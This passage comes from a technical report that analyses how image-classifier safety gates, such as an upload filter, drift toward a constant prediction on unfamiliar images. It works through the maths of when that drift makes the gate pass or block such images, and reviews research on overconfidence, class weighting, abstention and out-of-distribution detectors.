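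In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed a related explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, for open-set recognition, in which a classifier must also reject images from classes absent from training. According to the hypothesis, deep networks succeed at this mainly because novel images lack familiar features, not because the networks detect anything new in them. For example, a network trained on cats and trucks has learned features for fur and wheels. A picture of a jellyfish activates few of them, so the network responds weakly.

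*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports two experiments in support of the hypothesis. One compares how well a model trained on MNIST digits rejects noisy images with how well it rejects handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. The paper attributes the gap to familiarity, since the characters share much more structure with digits than the noisy images do. The other uses CIFAR-10 and reduces larger pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, either by shrinking them, which keeps the overall scene, or by cropping them, which breaks up the scene and makes the features less familiar. The results agree with the hypothesis, but the evidence is indirect. Cropping also changes a picture's scale and texture, and either change could affect detection.

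The familiarity hypothesis and the account by Kang and colleagues both predict a weaker signal from novel images. The familiarity hypothesis alone cannot explain a drift toward the OCS, because it does not specify what a classifier outputs when the signal is weak. In the account by Kang and colleagues, the network's biases largely determine that output and move it toward the OCS.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that explanations based on familiarity overlook information that the network extracts and then discards. Their attenuation hypothesis is that the small weights that help a network distinguish its known classes also suppress features that could distinguish known classes from unknown ones. They built a recognition method that uses the features from both before and after this suppression, and found that removing either set made it worse.

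This fits the worked example, where the unfamiliar image had features of normal length in an unusual direction. The difference was clear in the features φ but absent from the product Wφ. A gate that outputs only p would therefore omit a difference that is still present in its late layer, which is one reason some OOD detectors use the features instead.

### A similar result for tabular models

A network can also produce the same output for all unfamiliar inputs even if its weights don't cancel anything out. The table-reading networks in *When to Trust a PFN* can do this through attention. The network scores each new row against every labelled example in the table. It then converts the scores into attention weights proportional to their exponentials, and the new row's features are the weighted average of the examples' representations.

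Suppose there are three labelled examples. A row that closely resembles the first example might have scores of 5, 0 and 0, which give weights of about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01. Its features depend almost entirely on that example. A row that resembles none of them might have scores of 0.1, 0 and 0, which give weights of about 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. Its features are close to the plain average of all three examples, and so are the features of any other row with nearly equal weights.

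The proof covers only a single attention layer and assumes nearly equal weights, which distance alone does not ensure. The scores are inner products, so they can differ more widely if a strange row has an unusually large internal representation, which would make its weights less equal.

The networks used in practice have many layers, so *When to Trust a PFN* also measures whether their features converge. In Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest types, replacing ordinary rows with strongly shifted ones reduced the average distance between each row's features and the mean by a factor of 2.1 in the network TabPFN and 1.5 in TabICL. This is consistent with the theory, but the shifted rows may have been more alike to begin with, which would have the same effect.

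The result does not carry over directly to image gates. A tabular network's attention can average over the labelled examples because they are part of its input, but an image classifier's input contains no training images. In a vision transformer, attention averages over patches of the image being classified. Equal weights would give the average patch of that image, which differs between a thermal-camera picture and a page of sheet music. The constant also comes from the average labelled example in the tabular case, whereas in the account by Kang and colleagues it comes from the biases.

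The test closest to vision in *When to Trust a PFN* used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs. A pretrained image network converted each photograph into a row of numbers, which the tabular networks classified. The shifted photographs were near-OOD, and the features converged much less than in Covertype. Their average distance from the mean fell from 8.90 to 7.22 in TabPFN and from 10.87 to 9.79 in TabICL.

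## When networks stay confident on unfamiliar images

If the signal from an unfamiliar image grows inside a network instead of shrinking, the output moves away from the optimal constant solution (OCS) and confidence can approach 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence approaches 1 along almost every direction if the input can move far enough. The proof covers any classifier built from ReLU units and standard layers such as convolution and pooling, however it was trained.

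### Why confidence approaches 1

The theorem concerns an input x multiplied by a growing number α, which moves the input along a ray from the origin. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and applies a single linear formula in each. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and return to it, so after a limited number of crossings it stays in one region.

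In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. With two classes, the difference between the logits is d = sα + c, where the slope s depends on the direction of x. The probability p approaches 1 if s is positive and 0 if s is negative, so confidence approaches 1 either way. With more classes, the probability of the class whose logit has the largest slope approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same slopes in every direction within a region. Hein and colleagues call this a very weak condition, which a normally trained network could hardly violate "unless the output of the network is constant anyway". The theorem also leaves out the rare directions in which the two largest slopes are equal.

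Common corrections do not help. Temperature scaling, for example, lowers confidence by dividing all logits by a fixed number, but α can grow by a larger factor and raise the confidence again. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would then accept them.

Other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, behave differently. Each logit in such a network is a sum of terms centred on the training examples, and every term shrinks towards zero with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that the network gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

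### A two-class example

Suppose a tiny version of the upload filter receives two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and has two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.2)

d = −3.5 − 5h₁ + 5h₂

The table follows the image (0.4, 0.2) as α grows.

| α | Input | h₁ | h₂ | d | p | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0 | −4.5 | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0 | −5.5 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
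| 2.5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.3 | −4.5 | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| 5 | (2, 1) | 1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | (4, 2) | 2 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 0.99997 | 0.99997 |

Above α = 2, both units are active and d equals 2α − 9.5. As α increases, the filter eventually assigns a probability close to 1 that the input is unsafe, although it classified the original image as safe.

This network also has exceptions. Along the direction (0.4, 0), the two units cancel each other once α passes 3, and d stays at −9.5. Along the direction (−1, 0), both units stay at zero, so only the bias of −3.5 remains and p is 0.03 at every α. In that region the two classes have identical slopes, which violates the theorem's condition, and the output is the OCS. Kang and colleagues explain the drift with an approximate version of this case.

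### Other activations and normalization

The theorem does not cover GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many recent networks use. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce the curve x² and found that the outputs of 14 grew without limit in both directions. A smooth activation alone therefore does not prevent this growth.

Layer normalization limits how confident a network can become on inputs far from its training data. It rescales a layer's activations to a standard size for each input, so a very large input does not produce very large activations. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the logits then stay bounded. They add that batch normalization gives no such protection, because it bounds the logits only for the training data.

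*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalization anywhere in an infinitely wide network trained with squared error bounds the network's expected output. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. In the paper's tests on one-dimensional data, the outputs of networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while those of normalized networks levelled off.

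Vision transformers use layer normalization, so the confidence of a gate built on one need not approach 1 as inputs grow. But confidence can still be very high when the output is bounded. If the difference d between the two logits can reach 10, confidence can reach 0.99995.

### An extra class for distant inputs

Rashid and colleagues propose a remedy for networks without such a bound. They add an output class for OOD inputs and compute its logit from the squares of the features:

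z_extra = w · φ(x)² + b

All the weights in w are positive, so the extra class's logit grows with the squares of the features and eventually overtakes the ordinary logits, which grow only in proportion to the features. For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues prove that the extra class gets the highest logit for almost every input scaled far enough. In a gate, this class would serve as the missing "cannot judge" output.

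Suppose the rank-one filter from the discussion of feature shrinkage has an extra class with both weights at 0.1 and a bias of −4. An unsafe training photograph, with features of length 1, has an "unsafe" logit of 3.25 and an extra logit of −3.9. At 100 times that length, the logits are about 498 and 996, so the filter chooses the extra class. At 10 times that length, they are about 48 and 6, so the filter still confidently labels any safe image with those features "unsafe".

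When an image's features shrink to zero, the squared term adds nothing, so the extra logit equals its bias, −4, and the extra class gets a probability of about 0.3%. Training on OOD examples might raise the bias enough to catch such an image, but the mathematical guarantee covers only features that grow.

Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images. They measured how many OOD inputs a detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images. In tests of CIFAR-10 networks on random inputs scaled by 10,000, a standard network missed 100%, a plain extra class without the squared term missed 20% on average over five runs, and their method missed none. On OOD inputs with permitted pixel values, the standard network missed 51.1%, the plain extra class 5.7% and their method 6.0%. The squared term solved the problem of unlimited scaling but made no clear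 difference on inputs that a site could receive, where the improvement came from training a class on OOD images.

### What changes when pixel values have limits

Some inputs, such as time, can grow without limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to models that predict a disease score from a brain scan and a time. The predictions approached their limiting distribution only a few years beyond the observed time points.

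Pixel values, however, have a maximum. If the two values in the worked example must lie between 0 and 1, α cannot exceed 2.5, where p is still 0.011. Brightening that image therefore cannot make the filter certain of "unsafe". Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images because pixel values are bounded.

Researchers tested whether networks stay confident on scaled-up noise when its pixel values are capped at the valid maximum. They first multiplied the pixel values of uniform random noise images until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house-number images. They then lowered every value above the maximum to the maximum. Each network's confidence still exceeded 95% on at least 98.7% of the images.

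This is strong evidence that networks can be confident on far-OOD images with permitted pixel values, but it covers only a narrow kind of image. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values ended up at the maximum, so the typical CIFAR-10 test image was mostly white with scattered darker specks.

Hein and colleagues also measured average confidence on ordinary images from other datasets and on smoothed noise, which they made by blurring random pixels and then stretching the contrast.

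| Training set | Its own test images | Images from other datasets | Smoothed noise | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.492 to 0.821 | 0.463 | 0.1 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.722 to 0.732 | 0.720 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.738 to 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.531 to 0.592 | 0.614 | 0.01 |

Confidence fell on every kind of unfamiliar image, as Kang and colleagues' hypothesis predicts, but it stayed far above the level of a flat output. Confidence can't exceed 1, so at most 19% of the noise images could have had a flat output from the CIFAR-10 network. Both CIFAR networks were more confident on noise than on real photographs from other datasets. If drift depended only on how much an image differs from the training data, noise should have produced the lowest confidence.

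In another experiment, Hein and colleagues made half of each training batch smoothed noise and trained the network to assign equal probability to every class for those images. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence dropped to 0.100 on such noise and from 0.800 to 0.327 on pictures of house numbers. It barely changed on CIFAR-100, from 0.764 to 0.761. The CIFAR-100 pictures show other everyday objects and animals, and they share many features with the network's training images.

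### How images become unfamiliar

Multiplying an input by a constant keeps its pattern and strengthens it. Most changes that make a photograph unfamiliar alter the pattern instead and affect the features differently.

Blur removes edges and fine texture, so units that respond to those details receive a weaker signal. A sketch keeps an object's outlines but loses its colour and surface, and ImageNet networks drifted toward the OCS on such drawings. Noise hides some details but also adds texture, which may resemble something the network has learned. A new object can contain many familiar parts, and *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a model confidently confuses new categories with similar known ones.

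Kang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, reporting cases that contradict their own hypothesis. They tested their age-predicting networks on face photographs degraded by blur or by impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. As blur increased, the features shrank and the predictions approached the OCS. As impulse noise increased, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the OCS, even though the OOD score rose.

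The networks also predicted higher ages for the noisier faces. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, so the noise made a face look older, but they did not test this. One test would be to train a network on the same faces to predict something unrelated to skin texture, then add the same noise. If the wrinkle explanation is right, that network's features should grow less than the age-predicting networks' features.

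Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with digits they had altered to mislead a network. The features grew, and the outputs moved away from the OCS.

Salehi and colleagues describe similar evidence from a larger network, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. In a late layer, the average activation was nearly the same for every unit on ordinary images, but it varied much more on OOD images, where some units had sharp positive peaks. *ReAct* (2021) introduced a method that caps these activations, for example at the 90th percentile of ordinary activations, which made OOD images easier to detect. An unfamiliar image can therefore strongly activate a few units even if it resembles no training image as a whole.

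### The condition that reconciles the results

Both results follow from how the final layer uses the features. If an unfamiliar image activates features that the layer weights heavily, the output can be confident. If it activates few of them, or their contributions cancel, the output depends mostly on the biases. Distance from the training data affects confidence only by changing those features.

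The rank-one filter can produce both outcomes. For the unfamiliar image, p stays at 0.03 no matter how long the feature vector gets. For the partly unfamiliar image, doubling the feature vector raises d from 2.5 to 8.5 and p from 0.92 to 0.9998.

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) similarly implies that a classifier that detects novelty only by the absence of familiar features will not detect it in an image that combines those features in a new way.

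The upload filter is likely to show drift on a blank frame or a heavily blurred photograph. A harmless picture of sand dunes might instead activate features that the filter learned from bare skin, which would raise p well above the base rate. An unsafe picture in an unfamiliar format could activate features of ordinary scanned documents, and p could then fall below 0.03. The second premise of the argument is therefore true of only some far-OOD images.

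The condition can explain results after someone has measured the features, but it gives little help in predicting which images will activate them. Few people would have guessed that noise would make a network estimate an older age for a face. Kang and colleagues also say that they cannot yet characterize when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

Rocha and colleagues (2026) also hold that both results are correct in their own settings, but they distinguish those settings by architecture. They expect outputs to grow without limit in networks that predict an unbounded number without normalization, and to converge where normalization or a softmax limits the output. This distinction works better for regression than for classification, because softmax caps probabilities at 1 but still allows a wrong prediction to come close to 1, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

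Rocha and colleagues call convergence "in some respect the more dangerous" of the two behaviors, because a plausible middling value attracts less suspicion than one that is obviously growing out of control. For example, an age estimator's prediction near the average age looks reasonable for almost any face, while a prediction of 400 years is clearly wrong. The difference is smaller for the upload filter, whose output always lies between 0 and 1. If it wrongly gives an unsafe image a p of 0.0001, that value looks as normal as 0.03.

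## How a constant prediction becomes a pass or a block

The third premise is that the threshold turns the constant into a pass. Once an image's output has reached the OCS, the decision depends only on the loss, the share of unsafe images in the training set, any extra weight on those images, and the threshold, all of which the developers chose in advance. From here on, this report assumes that 5% of the upload filter's training photographs are unsafe, rather than 3%, to give rounder numbers.

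### The constant for each loss

With cross-entropy, an unsafe photograph adds −ln p to the loss and a safe one adds −ln(1 − p). If r is the share of unsafe photographs and the filter gives every image the same p, the average loss is

L(p) = −r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

The derivative of the average loss with respect to p, −r/p + (1 − r)/(1 − p), is zero at p = r, so the OCS is the base rate r. For r = 0.05, a constant prediction of 0.05 has an average loss of 0.199, while a constant prediction of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. At p = 0.05, the logit difference d is ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94.

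With squared error and labels of 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", the average loss of a constant f is r(1 − f)² + (1 − r)f², which is also smallest at f = r. More generally, the OCS for squared error is the mean label. Suppose the site's annotators rate each photograph's severity from 0 to 10, the average rating is 0.4, and the site blocks at 5. If the model predicts the constant 0.4, the site passes the photograph. Kang and colleagues note that squared-error predictions contain no explicit measure of uncertainty, so a score of 0.4 could equally come from drift or from a mildly suggestive holiday photograph.

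Developers with few unsafe examples often multiply the loss on those examples by a weight. If the weights are w₁ for unsafe images and w₀ for safe ones, the average loss becomes

L(p) = −w₁ r ln p − w₀(1 − r) ln(1 − p)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

OCS = w₁r / (w₁r + w₀(1 − r))

Weighting unsafe images by 19 and safe ones by 1 moves the constant prediction from 0.05 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.95) = 0.5. The weighting adds ln(w₁/w₀) to the logit difference d. Here that is ln 19 ≈ 2.94, which exactly cancels the unweighted value of d, about −2.94.

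Training on each unsafe photograph 19 times as often, or discarding safe photographs until the two classes were equal in size, would move the OCS to the same value. The constant therefore depends on the balance of classes during training. A filter could have a constant of 0.5 even on a site where one upload in a thousand is unsafe.

### From the constant to a decision

With a threshold of t, the filter blocks an image at the constant when

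(w₁/w₀) · r/(1 − r) ≥ t/(1 − t)

The table applies this rule to six possible versions of the filter.

| Unsafe share in training | Weight on unsafe images | Constant | Threshold | Decision at the constant | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Pass | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.5 | Pass | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Block, with no margin | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Pass | 0.5 |
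| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Block | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Block, with no margin | 0.5 |

The first version fails open by a wide margin, since the odds of "unsafe" at its constant would have to be 19 times higher before it blocked anything. Where the constant is exactly at the threshold, the table lists "block" only because the site blocks at p = 0.5 as well as above it. A real network won't match the OCS that precisely, and a small error in either direction determines whether every drifted image is passed or blocked.

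Operators can also accidentally undo the effect of weighting. A weight of 19 makes the filter more likely to block ordinary photographs. If operators respond to complaints by raising the threshold to 0.8, the filter will pass any input whose score has drifted to 0.5.

The unweighted filter with a threshold of 0.03 blocks nearly all drifted images, but their outputs are bunched near 0.05. If the operators raise the threshold to 0.06, the filter will pass nearly all of them. Few ordinary photographs have a p between 0.03 and 0.06 if the filter separates them well, so a check on ordinary traffic would show little change.

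### Images that drift only part of the way

An unsafe image can pass well before its output reaches the constant. Kang and colleagues' averages don't show how a single image's output changes. Suppose, for illustration only, that the filter gives a clear unsafe image a d of +3, and that d falls linearly toward −2.94 as the image becomes stranger.

| Share of the way to the constant | d | p | Decision at threshold 0.5 | Confidence |
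|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.95 | Block | 0.95 |
| 25% | 1.51 | 0.82 | Block | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.51 | Block | 0.51 |
| 75% | −1.46 | 0.19 | Pass | 0.81 |
| 100% | −2.94 | 0.05 | Pass | 0.95 |

The decision changes just after the halfway point. An unsafe image that starts nearer the threshold, at d = 1, begins to pass about 25% of the way along, and one that starts at d = 6 begins to pass at about 67%.

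Confidence falls as the output approaches the threshold, then rises on the other side. A rule that flags confidence below 0.8 would catch this image between about 27% and 74% of the way but miss it at the end, when the output depends least on what the image shows.

With a threshold of 0.03, the same unsafe image stays blocked all the way to the constant, and the errors are harmless images that get blocked. A harmless image that starts at d = −6 has p = 0.002. Its p rises as the prediction drifts toward the constant, and the filter starts blocking the image about 83% of the way there.

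### Why the label set matters

Drift is much easier to notice in a classifier with many equally common classes. With 1,000 such classes, confidence at the OCS is 0.1%, and almost any rule for flagging low confidence would catch that. The upload filter's confidence in "safe" at its OCS is 95%, which looks like a normal decision about an ordinary picture.

Confidence at the cross-entropy OCS equals the share of the most common training class. If 1% of the training photographs are unsafe, the drifted output has a confidence of 0.99. A rarer unsafe class therefore makes the failure harder to see and also moves the constant farther below the threshold.

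Finer labels could expose the drift without any change to the images. Suppose the developers sort the same training photographs into 20 categories of equal size, 19 of them safe (such as pets, food and landscapes) and one unsafe. The probability of the unsafe category at the OCS is still 0.05, and the filter still passes the image. But the largest probability is now 0.05 instead of 0.95, so a low-confidence rule would flag the image. The operators would have to compute confidence over all 20 categories. If the system first adds up the probabilities of the 19 safe ones, the confidence is 0.95 again and the rule doesn't flag the image.

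Weighting also makes drift easier to see, because a constant prediction of 0.5 has the lowest possible confidence with two classes. Lowering the threshold changes the decision but leaves the confidence at 0.95.

### Class weights can lose their effect

The weighted OCS is the best constant prediction for the weighted loss, but a trained network may not output it. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of each. They trained 17 versions, with class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favor of cats to 256 to 1 in favor of dogs, using nine random starting points for each. They then tested the networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and on 1,000 images of random noise.

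Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relation between the weights and that share on cats and dogs, the eight unfamiliar classes or noise. On the unfamiliar classes, an average of 74% of the differently weighted networks agreed on an image's label, compared with 71% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each weight, which slightly favors the first group, but the comparison suggests that the weights mattered little by the end of training.

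The effect of a loss weight can fade during training. Once a network classifies a training image correctly by a large margin m in the logits, the cross-entropy loss on that image is close to e^(−m). A weight of 19 changes this to e^(−(m − 2.94)), which is equivalent to subtracting 2.94 from the margin. That is a large change when margins are around 3 and a small one when they are around 30. If a network can classify every training image correctly, further training keeps increasing the margins, and the position of the boundary depends less and less on the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained this effect formally for deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

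Penalizing large network weights (L2 regularization) restored some of the effect of weighting, as did batch normalization. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Many developers use such a penalty or stop training early, so weighting may still change a real gate's constant prediction, though how much depends on settings they probably chose for other reasons. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect also faded when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, so the fading is not limited to small convolutional networks.

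The noise images test the formula more directly. By the end of training, nearly all the networks classified nearly all the noise images as cats. With equal classes and no weights, the optimal constant solution (OCS) is 0.5 for each class. With a weight of 256 on dogs, the OCS is 0.996 for "dog", but the networks still classified the images as cats.

This is strong evidence against using the weighted OCS to predict what a heavily trained network does with noise. It is weaker evidence against the unweighted formula, because the noise tests by Geirhos and colleagues give only labels, and a label doesn't show whether the output for "cat" was 0.51 or near 1. But in a gate with a balanced training set and a threshold of 0.5, even that small a lean toward one class would decide every case, and its developers couldn't tell from the class sizes whether it would fail open or closed.

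The constant can also differ from the base rate in an unweighted gate, for instance if rare unsafe images make up a large share of the margin points that determine the bias. The difference matters more when the constant is close to the threshold. For the filter with a constant of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.5, even a large error in the predicted constant would leave the decision unchanged, while a very small error could change it for the versions with a constant of 0.5.

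### Evidence from imbalanced training sets

The premise needs unfamiliar images to receive the common label when one class dominates the training set. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, argue that a classifier's output on an OOD image should equal the class shares in the training data. Their proof uses Bayes' rule. If an OOD image x is statistically independent of the known classes y, then

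P(y | x) = P(x)P(y)/P(x) = P(y)

The proof is sound, but it describes the true probabilities, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the network's softmax output matches them. Training encourages that match only on images like the training data. The independence assumption is also less plausible for a gate than for a car classifier shown a picture of an animal, because the features of an unfamiliar weapon, for instance, may well contain information about whether the picture is unsafe.

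Jiang and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. They trained a ResNet101 on increasingly imbalanced samples of ImageNet and measured how well OOD detectors could separate ordinary images from four sets of photographs that shared no classes with them. When the model was trained on the most imbalanced sample, a detector that used plain confidence had an average AUROC of 0.600. With its threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, it missed 95.4% of the OOD images, about the same as accepting images at random. Detectors generally did better when the model was trained on a balanced sample of the same size, so the small training set alone doesn't explain the failure.

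Jiang and colleagues then changed the detectors to treat an output close to the training shares as a sign of an OOD image. The average AUROC rose from 0.607 to 0.777 for ODIN, which adjusts the input and softens the probabilities before taking the largest, and from 0.599 to 0.730 for the energy score, which combines all the logits. Plain confidence gained only 0.007. The larger gains are consistent with OOD outputs tending toward the training shares, but a detector can improve for other reasons, and AUROC doesn't measure how close the outputs were to those shares.

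The corrected version of confidence subtracts each class's training share from its predicted probability and takes the largest difference. For the upload filter, this reduces to |p − 0.05|. A fully drifted image then scores 0, the lowest possible value, instead of getting a misleading 95% confidence. But a safe photograph with a p of 0.001 scores only 0.049. Because p can't go below 0, even the clearest safe image scores at most 0.05, which leaves little room to separate safe images from drifted ones.

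In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined the errors of three detectors, using a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The OOD images that the detectors missed mostly received the labels of common classes, while the ordinary images that they wrongly flagged mostly belonged to rare classes.

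If the same pattern holds for the upload filter, unfamiliar images would tend to pass as "safe" without an alarm, while many of the alarms would be for familiar kinds of unsafe photographs, which the filter might already be blocking correctly.

The count covers only the OOD images that got past a detector, so it doesn't show how the network labeled the others. Liu and colleagues also explain the pattern differently from Kang and colleagues. They propose that a common class takes up a large region of the feature space, so unfamiliar images are likely to fall inside it. Both explanations lead to the same pass for a single gate decision, but they would produce different records in a monitor. Images scattered across a large region could have many different values of p, whereas the drift that Kang and colleagues describe would bring the values together.

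Class shares alone also seem to describe only part of what happens. When Liu and colleagues corrected their detector's training using only those shares, its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.898. A correction that the network learned for each class and image raised it to 0.922. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise found that class shares were not enough to correct the bias in laser scans of streets. They show a network labeling an armchair on the road as "road", one of the classes that dominate the data. A single example from a different kind of sensor is weak evidence about image gates, but it shows how serious the error can be when the common label is also the harmless one.

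### Training a network to abstain

Developers could try to choose a training task whose constant prediction leads to a cautious decision on unfamiliar images. Kang and colleagues tested this with their squared-error models, which predict a reward for each possible answer and for abstaining. The reward was +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining, and the system chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

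On CIFAR-10, each class is correct for a tenth of the images, so the OCS assigns it the average reward for always choosing it, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Abstaining always earns 0, so it has the highest reward under the OCS, and the system should abstain more often as its outputs drift toward the OCS.

A small drift in the output is enough to cause this. If the predicted reward for the right class moves in a straight line from +1 toward −3.5, it falls below 0 after 22% of the distance. The predictions for the wrong classes rise from −4 to −3.5, so they stay below the reward for abstaining.

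Kang and colleagues compared this system with a standard cross-entropy classifier on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets. The two earned similar rewards on ordinary images. As the shift increased, the reward-predicting system abstained more often and its advantage grew, whereas the standard classifier almost never abstained. A third system, which served as an upper bound, abstained whenever the classifier's confidence was below 0.8, the break-even point for these rewards (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0). Kang and colleagues adjusted the third system's confidence using the shifted test data, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The reward-predicting system came much closer to this upper bound than the standard classifier did.

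The experiment shows that the training task can change how a network handles unfamiliar images. The comparison with the standard classifier is less informative than it looks, because abstaining was never the correct answer in that classifier's training. Giving that classifier an ordinary confidence threshold would have made the comparison more demanding. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that better methods for deciding when to abstain probably exist.

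The same rewards would not protect the upload filter. With 5% unsafe photographs, the average reward for answering "safe" is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75. For "unsafe", it is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−4) = −3.75. Abstaining earns 0, so the best constant answer is "safe", and a drifted image passes just as before. Guessing "safe" earns more than abstaining because safe photographs are so common, whereas the classes in Kang and colleagues' example were equally common, so any guess earned less on average than abstaining.

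To make the filter abstain when the model outputs the constant prediction, the developers would have to set the penalty for passing an unsafe image above 19. At 19, the average reward for answering "safe" is 0.95 − 0.05 × 19 = 0. With a penalty of 40 and the other rewards unchanged, it is 0.95 − 2 = −1.05, so abstaining is the better choice.

The higher penalty also affects ordinary images. For an image with probability p of being unsafe, passing it has an expected reward of (1 − p) − 40p, which is positive only if p is below 1/41, or about 0.024. Blocking has a positive expected reward only if p is above 0.8, so the filter abstains between those values. Developers could get much the same behavior from a standard classifier by setting two thresholds and sending everything between them to a human reviewer. With either design, the middle range has to include the constant prediction of 0.05,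 and some ordinary photographs will also fall inside it.

### What failing closed costs

A lower threshold or a larger weight can turn the pass into a block, but the block is also a guess. Suppose a site receives 10,000 far-OOD uploads a day and 5% of them are unsafe. The site publishes 500 unsafe images a day if its filter passes them all, and withholds 9,500 harmless ones if the filter blocks them all. Blocking may mainly affect particular groups, such as people who post microscope pictures or scanned music.

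If M is the harm from publishing one unsafe image, measured in wrongly withheld harmless ones, and q is the share of these uploads that are unsafe, then blocking them all does less harm than passing them all when

M > (1 − q)/q

At q = 0.05, blocking unfamiliar images is better than passing them only if M exceeds 19. If those were the only options, a site whose owners judge M to be 10 would do better to pass them.

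By the same reasoning, a fail-open gate could be a reasonable design. The best threshold for a well-calibrated filter on ordinary images is 1/(1 + M), which is about 0.09 at M = 10. The filter therefore passes an image when its prediction is the constant 0.05, and passing is the less harmful decision when only the base rate is known. Any unsafe images passed this way are still silent failures.

The defense holds only if unfamiliar uploads are unsafe as often as the training photographs were. But people who want to get prohibited pictures past a filter have a reason to use unusual formats. If 30% of the unfamiliar uploads are unsafe, blocking is better whenever M exceeds 2.3, and the filter from the previous example makes the wrong choice for all of them. The constant comes from training, so it doesn't change with the share of unfamiliar uploads that are unsafe.

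The consequences of an error also differ between systems. If the safety checker in an image generator blocks a harmless picture, the user can often request another easily. A photo site may have no substitute for a user's picture of a particular event. Sending uncertain images to human reviewers avoids both errors but requires staff. At one minute per image, reviewing 10,000 images a day would take about 167 hours of staff time daily.

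## Whether an added detector raises the alarm

The argument's fourth premise is that no OOD detector flags an image on which the gate's output has drifted. Whether this is true depends largely on whether the detector computes its score from the features φ, the logits z or the probability p, because information that the gate loses at one step is missing from all later ones.

### What the detectors compute

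The simplest score is confidence:

S_conf = max_c p_c

In a two-class gate, confidence depends only on p, so it contains nothing that the gate's decision didn't already use.

The energy score combines all the logits:

S_energy = ln Σ_c exp(z_c)

Energy-based detectors flag images with low energy scores. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that energy, unlike confidence, depends on the size of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 10 and 7 give the same probabilities as logits of 3 and 0, about 0.95 and 0.05, but their energy scores are 10.05 and 3.05. Liang and colleagues propose a different score, the average gap between the largest logit and the others. With two classes, that gap is the difference between the two logits, which already determines the confidence.

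Mahalanobis distance uses the features. The developer computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how training features vary around those means. The score is the distance to the closest class:

S_Maha = min_c (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions in which training images vary little, so a small departure in one of those directions can count for more than a large one in a direction where they vary a lot.

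A nearest-neighbor detector stores the training features and measures how close the new image comes to them. For example, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, add the distances to the two closest stored vectors, m₁ and m₂:

S_NN = ‖φ − m₁‖ + ‖φ − m₂‖

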